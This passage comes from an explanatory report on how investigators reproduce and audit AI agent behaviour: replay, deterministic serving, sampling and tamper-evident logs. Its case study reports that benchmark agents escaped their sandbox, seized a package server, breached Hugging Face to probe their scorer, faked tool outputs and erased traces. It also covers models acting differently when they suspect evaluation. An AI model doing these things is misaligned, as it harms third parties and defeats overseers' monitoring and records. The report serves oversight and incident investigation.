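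Auditors would therefore do better to state which version they tested, which test set they used and how much change they allow than to set an expiry date. The finding then lapses when a later version exceeds the limit. Running 3,000 test messages every night would give the support agent more test conversations than real ones, so the shop might run a short set nightly and the full set weekly. Some findings need less retesting. If the payment service blocks all refunds above €100 and the agent cannot change that rule, the finding that the agent never refunds more than €100 holds however the agent changes.

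The sequence of changes also matters legally. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" can take a high-risk system outside its original conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), adaptation that the provider anticipated does not count, but unplanned drift is the hardest case. A provider that cannot replay memory updates and tool choices cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation in an agent's replies, so it cannot tell whether the original assessment still applies.

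## What investigators could examine after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct what a large group of AI agents had done weeks earlier. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but from July 8 many of them exchanged messages and reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the benchmark would score them.

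The attack is relevant here because the agents altered infrastructure they shared and some of the records of their own actions. The system was not self-modifying in the strict sense, since an evaluation runs a model without changing its weights. But the message board served as shared memory, so what an agent did on July 11 depended on what others had posted by then. To understand an agent's decision, investigators needed the board as it stood at that moment, and the agents had had access to part of the evidence.

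### What OpenAI preserved

OpenAI began preserving evidence before the attack. Heavy use by its agents brought down the package server on July 4, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator rights to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh server. According to Wijk and colleagues, this erased the messages on an earlier board, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes that board as wiped. Replacing the live server would not have damaged the storage that OpenAI had set aside, and some record of the earlier board survived, since the technical report quotes a note that an agent left on May 12. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe and had to rely on OpenAI's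 assurance that they were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6.

Preserved files also helped OpenAI discover its part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident.

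Evidence left on a live system can be dangerous, however. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. A sealed copy would have preserved the material for investigators and kept it away from other agents.

OpenAI had shut down the main model's family and locked its weights by July 23, apart from one checkpoint that it found and shut down on July 29. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. OpenAI (2026) described the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. OpenAI appears to have identified and preserved the weights but deliberately made them unavailable to run. It can presumably reverse this, which would not be possible if it had deleted the model.

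### Three visits and a growing set of records

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had no direct access to the company's systems but could ask for data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

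The original plan was a single visit, beginning on July 29. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. It then added about 200 more and a July 20 dump of the main message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

The investigators could use the board to check that selection. On their second visit, in early August, they took 100 random messages, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found transcripts for three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Without the board, the outside investigators would have had much more trouble discovering that they were missing most of the attack.

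OpenAI responded by widening the data. It searched for ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board, and this produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The total came to about 1,300. On their third visit, in mid-August, the investigators traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
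| Found the agent, or one whose script probably wrote it, but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The investigators concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 messages supports these figures only roughly, since finding 93 of them is consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The test also measures coverage only of the board, so an agent that never used the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The investigators did find agents sharing files elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the traffic.

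The shop could similarly compare its event log with the payment service's list of refunds. The comparison can reveal a gap even if both records are incomplete.

### Estimating when each action happened

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them.

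Agents sometimes learned the time while working, for example from a web server's response. If an agent saw the time at entries a and b of its transcript, the investigators estimated the time of any entry i between them by assuming that every entry took equally long:

t(i) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) · (i − a) / (b − a)

Say an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 300. The formula puts entry 250 at 14:05. If a single command at entry 210 took eight of those ten minutes, the true time was closer to 14:09.

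To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the times on either side and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. But known times tend to cluster, so the tests are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without them.

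This is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on July 11 after one had found a way in and another had posted a working version. It is not always accurate enough to show which of two agents acted first. A shared event log with sequence numbers would have recorded the order directly.

### Missing and altered evidence

Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity. Some appear to end too early, though the investigators did not know how many. In one case, a script that an agent had started posted a message about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. Others had gaps because the agent's container had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had no memory of sending.

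Chandy and Lamport's markers prevent this kind of mismatch between the board and the reset agents. Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

Agents had also faked some of the recorded tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the set, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs, but neither report reconciles them.

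Agents could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI took the board dump on July 20, since they had gained administrator rights to the package server on July 13 and again on July 19. The investigators thought this unlikely, because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages and saw little reason for agents to tamper with them. But they had no transcripts of the later intrusion, so they could not rule it out. Tamper-evident records might have allowed them to do so.

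Even the surviving records were too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits. It produced well over a thousand pages, but it overlooked a large amount of data for one graph, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledged that other errors probably remained and that they might not have noticed deliberate deception.

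### Questions the transcripts could answer

In July, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate an AI system's propensities (what it tends to do) after an incident. OpenAI and the investigators then agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in the post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three other topics from the post, which are the last three in this table.

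| Question | Evidence it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Transcripts | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | Transcripts | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw |
| What happened, and in what order? | Transcripts, board and estimated times | A day-by-day account, with some uncertainty over times |
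| What reasons did the agents give? | Written reasoning | Mostly to learn about the scorer |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Transcripts | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Board and transcripts | Yes, on a large scale |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Transcripts; new runs for a firm test | Probably, through tasks with no solution |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Records from other periods and tests | Outside the agreement |
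| Would the agents have done worse things in other circumstances? | A runnable model | Outside the agreement |
| How did training produce the behaviour, and how could developers correct it? | Training records and old checkpoints; new runs to test a correction | Outside the agreement |

Investigators can also compare the records of so many agents. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also tended to be more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both patterns support the explanation that agents looked for ways to cheat after long, unsuccessful work on impossible tasks.

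The comparisons have limits because the agents influenced one another. The 700 agents that joined the attack did not decide independently, so nobody can use the July transcripts to work out how often one of OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face without encouragement from the others.

### Questions that needed a runnable model

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with answers they found by a forbidden route within hours of starting the board. Investigators could examine whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known there was no such check.

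The transcripts suggest that many would not. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code. But 89 also wanted task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. A proper test would tell one group of agents the truth about the scorer, leave another group misinformed and compare them. That test requires the model, its harness, the tasks, the board as it stood before the attack, and simulated versions of the package server and Hugging Face. Investigators had most of the board's contents but could not run the model that drove the attack.

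Investigators would find it equally hard to infer from a transcript whether the agents would have done more harm. One agent realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but it continued the attack. As with the refund in the shop's log, investigators cannot tell from one recorded decision how often the agent would have decided differently.

GPT-5.6 Sol remained available, so investigators could in principle have run behavioural tests on it. The results might not have applied to the missing research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The agreement also excluded these questions, and six days left little time for them.

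OpenAI ran some tests of this kind. It built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found in preliminary experiments that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in its commercial products. It did not identify the model it tested. If the tested model was not the main research model, the finding is weaker evidence about what would have prevented this attack.

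OpenAI ran another test using only transcripts from the incident. It applied its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. But an agent may try something else after a reviewer blocks an action, and researchers would have to run the agent again to find out what it would do.

OpenAI also studied training, which the outside investigators had agreed not to cover. It reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during a run that contributed to the main model. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Investigators could learn more by testing saved checkpoints from that run, as the shop could test its old adapters, but only if OpenAI kept enough of them and let someone run them.

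OpenAI had a strong safety reason to disable the model immediately. Agents using it had escaped their sandbox, found previously unknown flaws in the package server and broken into another company. On July 20, nobody could be confident that a second sandbox would hold them. That does not mean the model should stay sealed permanently. Investigators could still run an isolated copy later, with simulated tools and no internet access, under whatever access rules applied.

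### Later inquiries

There appears to be no public account of anyone outside OpenAI running the model since, though OpenAI could have granted access privately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. California's attorney general later sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly run dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

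OpenAI has also extended its own review far beyond the July transcripts. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* reports that OpenAI expects its examination of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. The article also covers a report by the cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security, which found that OpenAI's agents had tried to erase their traces after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. If a log from those agents shows little activity, reviewers will therefore have to consider whether some entries are missing.

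In October, a dispute arose over contact with outside investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who had helped investigate the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been METR's main technical contact and that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Wijk and colleagues had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the transcripts.

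## Whether a pinned copy behaves as the original did

Suppose the shop kept everything it needed. Its investigators rebuild the agent as it was at 11:42 on day 40 and send it the customer's message about parcel 5512, but the copy asks her for a photo instead of refunding €40. The copy may lack something the original had, the reply may differ by chance, or the model may have detected the test and behaved more carefully. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and investigators can't tell from the reply alone which is right.

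### What counts as the same behaviour

Investigators can hold a copy to three standards.

| Standard | What has to match | What the shop could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Every word of the reply and every tool call | Showing that the pinned state and the log account for everything |
| Same action | The decision and its consequences, whatever the wording | Testing a repair against a known incident |
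| Same distribution of actions | How often the agent takes each action over many runs | Estimating how likely the refund was, and what made it likelier |

A pinned copy can give the same reply as the original without being equally likely to give it. If the original would have refunded this customer 90% of the time and the copy would do so 2% of the time, both could still issue the refund once, in the same words. Conversely, two agents with exactly the same distribution of replies will often give different replies when each is run once.

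"Same action" is the vaguest of these standards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case, involving a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in the decision "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human. In three compliance cases, an open model called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

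Even the 84% may be too high. When the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's reply to a data-repair case, it recorded "quarantine", and the logs do not distinguish those entries from real decisions. The number of runs also matters. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but in all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time.

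The shop should therefore decide what to compare before it runs anything. For a wrong refund, it should compare the amount and the recipient and can ignore the wording of the apology.

### State missing from the snapshot

A snapshot can match its hash and still be incomplete, because the hash covers only what someone chose to save. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored each snapshot five times, using the same random seed each time, and the five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states.

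The pinned copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run. The final grade was the same in every condition, so checking only the grade would not have revealed the problem.

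The shop can run a similar check before it has an incident to investigate. It takes a snapshot, logs the live agent's next ten minutes, restores the snapshot, and feeds the copy the same messages and the recorded model replies. Every action the copy takes should match the live agent's. Comparing two copies with each other is not enough, because both can lack the same part of the original. The snapshot should store the random number generator's position in a form that investigators can restore for an exact replay or replace for later tries that need fresh randomness.

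Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied the same problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They used an archive of 147 runs by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For all 71 runs that failed, they executed the agent's recorded code again without the model, twice under each of two controls, for a total of 284 attempts. The first control restored only the settings that the original runs had declared, including the random seed. The second also reset the random-number generator before every step.

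| What had to match the archive in both attempts | Declared settings only | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

(One run never finished within the time limit, so nobody knows how it would have ended.)

On the strictest test, 26 more runs passed under the second control than under the first, but the difference was only four when the text no longer counted. Most of the difference came from login tokens, the temporary passes that an app issues when somebody logs in. In 25 runs under the first control, a token's printed expiry differed from the archive, so the runs failed the strict test. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the archived database and verdict, and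 the other was the run that never finished.

In four other runs, the text and verdict matched, but the phone app's database held different password-reset codes. Text matching was therefore too strict for some runs and too lax for these four.

Reconstructions with matching end states can still behave differently. In one run, both reconstructions passed every check, although the agent had received 20 different login tokens under the first control and the same token every time under the second. The researchers then had each reconstruction log out and try the earliest token again. The first accepted the token and created a playlist, while the second refused it. Comparing databases could not reveal this difference because the app kept its list of cancelled tokens in RAM.

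These tests used one old version of one benchmark, so they do not show how often a production snapshot would miss something. They do suggest checking random-number generators, login sessions, and anything an outside service keeps only in RAM. The tests also used recorded code, which does not react to what an app prints. A live model reads a token's expiry time and might act on it, so a difference that was harmless here could matter to the shop.

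### Why the same input can give different output

Even a copy with nothing missing may give a different reply, because the order of addition affects rounding here as it does in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰ and disappears.

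A language model uses many sums like these to score every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one that is. The model then bases the rest of its output on different preceding text.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server running a model will repeat its output exactly if it receives exactly the same set of requests, so the output varies because the set of requests changes. Engineers often blame the GPU for adding numbers in an unpredictable order, which can happen during training but, according to the lab, does not happen when a model answers requests.

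A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch to keep the GPU busy. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end, which changes the order in which the same numbers are added. The agent's reply at 11:42 on day 40 therefore depended very slightly on how many other customers were sending requests at the time, even though none of their text reached it.

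Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

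The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The company rewrote the kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) for the three operations that involve long sums. One of these operations, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might give 250 to each of four cores, or 500 to each of two, depending on how busy the GPU is. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

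Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after one improvement to that version.

### A quiet server hides rare answers

Batch effects can mislead anyone who tests an isolated copy at temperature zero. The investigators are its only users, so if they send one request at a time, the batch size is always one. The same request then always gets the same answer, and a thousand runs reveal no more than one. If the wrong refund, like the output "New York City", appears only at certain batch sizes, they might never see it. They should vary the load on the copy, or reproduce the load from day 40 if the shop logged it.

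Rounding differences matter much less at higher temperatures. The model already picks each token partly by chance, and rounding changes the probabilities only slightly, so the copy's distribution of actions should stay very close to the original's.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in a different order from ordinary ones, so switching them on only for the copy will not reproduce a reply the live server produced without them. The shop would have to use them for its live agent from the start and, as with repeating a training run, keep the same GPU type and software versions.

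### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer such a mode. When SGLang added it, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% on the mode's two faster configurations and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In one test, the ordinary mode gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode gave one.

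SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. The software derives its random numbers from a seed sent with each request, so the same input and seed always produce the same reply. If the shop logs the seeds, investigators can rerun a request with its original seed. A different reply then means that the copy is missing some state or running on different software, since chance is ruled out. To count how often the agent makes a refund, investigators use a new seed for each run.

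The modes support more models and hardware than they did in 2025. SGLang's mode at first covered only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only on one or two GPUs. SGLang's 2026 documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, also includes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer as a requirement. The 2026 edition also lists older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel.

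An operator should still test the mode on its own model and hardware. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first version on several small models and found that every model's output still changed with the batch, though they did not test the model vLLM's developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a post by the engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that fails intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passes on other hardware. That test uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. vLLM's public list of remaining work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, includes speculative decoding as a feature still to be added. In an unconfirmed report, an SGLang user said that a 400-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs gave different output at batch sizes of 32 and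 33.

Deterministic mode takes a third more computing time, which is a lot for a shop that mostly wants to know how often its agent goes wrong. The shop could use that mode only for conversations about refunds. An operator that rents its model usually can't choose deterministic mode, because the provider controls the batches.

### How many runs are enough

A 95% chance of catching a 2% fault takes 149 runs, as it did during a hold. For a behaviour that appears in a share p of independent runs, the exact number is:

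n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| How often the behaviour appears | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A failure to reproduce the fault means little unless the number of runs is reported with it. By the same formula, if the copy makes no wrong refund in 59 runs, the investigators can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%. They cannot say that the rate is zero or even low. If the true rate were 1%, 59 runs would still produce no wrong refunds 55% of the time, and with 100 conversations like this one every day, the shop would make about one wrong refund a day.

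A clean result also doesn't extend to other inputs. A customer who words her complaint differently may get a different decision, and a different note in the agent's memory may matter more than the wording. To investigate the refund on day 40, investigators with 299 runs need to send the original message every time, which measures one rate fairly well. An auditor looking for unknown faults would probably prefer to try 299 variations of the message, which might uncover a weakness that the original does not trigger.

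The original agent issued the wrong refund, but the copy issued no refunds in 299 runs. The original may have had a chance well below 1% of making this error. The shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and investigates only those that go wrong, so a one-in-a-thousand fault could turn up twice a day. But the copy may also be unfaithful, and more runs will not reveal this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the copy behaves. Before adding runs, the investigators should check the copy against the log, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did with their live runs.

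### Replay up to a chosen step

Replaying an episode entirely from recorded responses always ends in the refund, and starting again from the customer's first message may lead to a different conversation. Investigators can combine the two:

1. They restore the snapshot and replay the episode, answering every model call and tool call from the log. They check that each request matches the recorded one.
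2. At a chosen step they stop using the log, and change one thing or nothing.
3. From there the pinned model gives fresh replies, and simulated tools respond to it.
4. They repeat this many times with the change and many times without it, and compare how often the refund occurs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the copy makes the refund in 54 of 60 runs with the note that parcel 5512 is lost, and in 1 of 60 without it. The note then accounts for nearly all of the risk, which an investigator could not have learned by reading the log. The 60 runs with the note left in also confirm that the copy makes the mistake.

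Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much replaying the beginning of a recorded run helps to reproduce a failure. They collected 536 failures by teams of agents working on web tasks, then tried to reproduce each one three times from scratch and three times from the record, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Starting over reproduced the same failure in 67.97% of attempts. Replaying the record up to the failing step, then continuing live, reproduced it in 80.78%. This advantage of about 13 percentage points grew to 26 when at least nine steps came from the record, though most replays reused only two or three. Websites caused some of the remaining differences. In one replay, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error instead of the page the original run had received.

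In the same study, 39 of 54 successful runs failed at least once when each was repeated three times. Some failed tasks also succeeded without any repair, 6.90% of them within three reruns. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the data, but on a rerun one gave the accepted answer while acknowledging that it relied on general historical patterns. If the shop edits a skill, tries the day-40 message once and sees no refund, it therefore has very little evidence that the edit fixed the problem.

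When Luan and colleagues replayed the record to a step that looked suspicious and gave the agent instructions suited to the apparent fault, a single attempt succeeded in 20.15% of cases, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step without such instructions. Because the two methods differed in both the step and the instructions, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### Finding the step that caused the refund

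*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a hidden instruction in a message, decides to refund, calls the payment tool and then writes a polite confirmation. The payment call is usually not the step that went wrong, because it only carries out a decision the agent has already made. Language models do badly when asked to find the faulty step in a transcript, and the best accuracy on one benchmark that Shah cites was about 14%.

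Shah's system keeps every step before step k as recorded, has the same model generate step k again, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times. If regenerating step k often prevents the bad outcome, the original step k may have caused it.

Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because a crucial decision comes after it. Suppose the refund recurs in 60% of runs when the support agent restarts from its search of the notes, in 61% when it restarts from its decision, and in 99% when it restarts from the call to the payment tool. Shah's rule picks the latest step that still makes a clear difference when redone, which here is the decision.

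The rule is meant to find one step, but some faults need two things at once. For those, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each contributor adds across all combinations of the others. If the refund rate is 90% with both the day-31 skill and the mistaken note, and 2% with only one or neither, then each adds nothing when added first and 88 points when added second, for an average of 44 points. Removing them one at a time would attribute all 88 points to each.

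Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one, it recovered the decisive step. In another, it divided the blame between two steps at 0.44 and 0.45, for a total close to the correct 0.91. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the method finds the right step in a real agent with notes, skills and a live payment service. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the replay methods they reviewed, including this one, do not report how often restored runs agreed with the original.

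Editing the agent's memory does not undo its earlier actions. If the agent marked parcel 5512 as lost in the order system before the refund, deleting the note leaves that record in place, and the copy then faces a situation that could never have arisen. Investigators who want to learn the note's full effect have to go back to a point before the agent wrote it. If they only want to know whether reading it mattered, they can replace it with an unrelated note of the same length, so that the prompt does not also get shorter.

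### Testing a repair without running the model

Sometimes the shop needs to test the software around the model, for example to find out whether a new check in the payment tool would have stopped the refund. It can then run the new tool code on the model's recorded reply, instead of running the model on recorded tool results as usual.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that replays recorded incidents as tests. The researchers tried it on six small incidents, including a refund whose amount was taken from the order number. Each test sent the recorded model reply to the live tool. In all six incidents, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. The researchers then introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, while a version that answered every call from the record caught none because it never ran the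 tools. None of the errors the tests missed would have allowed the recorded unsafe action, though many were in code that the six recordings never reached.

A test like this gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, so the shop could run it before every software release. It doesn't test the agent's judgement, because Chawla and Koul simulated all the model's replies. A real agent might try another way to pay after the payment tool refused its request.

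### A model that recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if its input resembles a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

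Newer models have replaced o3, so those rates are out of date, but the problem remains. Beliefs about a test can also make behaviour worse, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents were trying to find out how the benchmark would score them. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a copy will behave better when it suspects a test.

Starting from the real recorded context should reduce the problem, and the notation shows why. The agent draws its action from π(a | s, x). If the copy has the same state s and receives the same input x as the original, the distribution is the same, whether the message comes from a customer or an investigator. The model has no other source of information. It can recognise the test only through something that differs from day 40, such as a different date, a missing credential or an oddly worded reply from a simulated payment service.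 (If the original itself suspected a test on day 40, a faithful copy will suspect one too, which is what the investigators want.)

The copy's first decision after the recorded part ends is therefore the most trustworthy. Every later decision depends partly on simulated responses, and a longer run gives the copy more chances to detect something artificial. This is a small problem in the refund case, because the investigators care about one decision, made within seconds of the customer's message. If an agent had misbehaved over several days, they would have to simulate days of responses from customers, couriers and colleagues.

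A pinned copy may recognize an audit as a test more easily than it would a replayed incident, because auditors usually want to know how the agent would handle situations that have not occurred and so have to invent them. Auditors can reduce this risk by starting with a real conversation and changing one detail, such as the refund amount. They should also start every run from the sealed state and keep their tests out of the live agent's training data, or the agent may learn to recognize audits.

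The shop can check how convincing its simulation is by giving the copy 100 transcripts, half from live service and half from simulated runs, and asking which are which. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time, so a score that high would mean the copy can distinguish simulated runs from live ones. A score near 50 is weaker evidence that it can't, because a model may pick up on differences that it does not report when asked. Investigators can also compare the refund rate in runs where the copy's written reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

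## Whether the copy and the record are genuine

Investigators usually receive both the copy of an agent and its log from the company they are investigating. Somebody at the shop who wanted to avoid explaining the refund on day 40 could remove an entry from the log. They could also hand over a milder adapter from day 38 labelled as day 40's, and the investigators could then run 299 tests on the wrong agent.

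They therefore have to establish both that nobody has altered the record and that the copy is the version that served customers. Establishing one does not establish the other, because they could receive an unaltered record with the wrong adapter or an altered record with the right one.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

eᵢ = (contentᵢ, H(eᵢ₋₁))

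Here eᵢ is an entry and H is the hash function. The table shows three simplified entries from day 40 with invented four-character hashes (real ones are usually 64 characters long).

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent notes that parcel 5512 is lost | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | The agent refunds €40 | 3fa9 | b17c |
| 3 | The agent corrects its note | b17c | 62d0 |

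If somebody changes €40 to €4, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e845. Entry 3 still contains b17c, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the edit.

The forger can fix this by writing e845 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 62d0 to, say, 09af. In a longer log, the forger would have to repair every later entry too. The shop's log grows by about 20,000 entries a day, so by day 46 there would be roughly 120,000 entries to repair, which a laptop can do in minutes. The forged log is then consistent. Its final hash has changed, but this reveals the forgery only if somebody outside the shop wrote down the old one.

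### Merkle trees and outside anchors

The shop can give its latest hash to an outsider without revealing anything about its customers. Proving a single entry later is more awkward, because the outsider would have to follow the chain from that entry to the lodged hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄:

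root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

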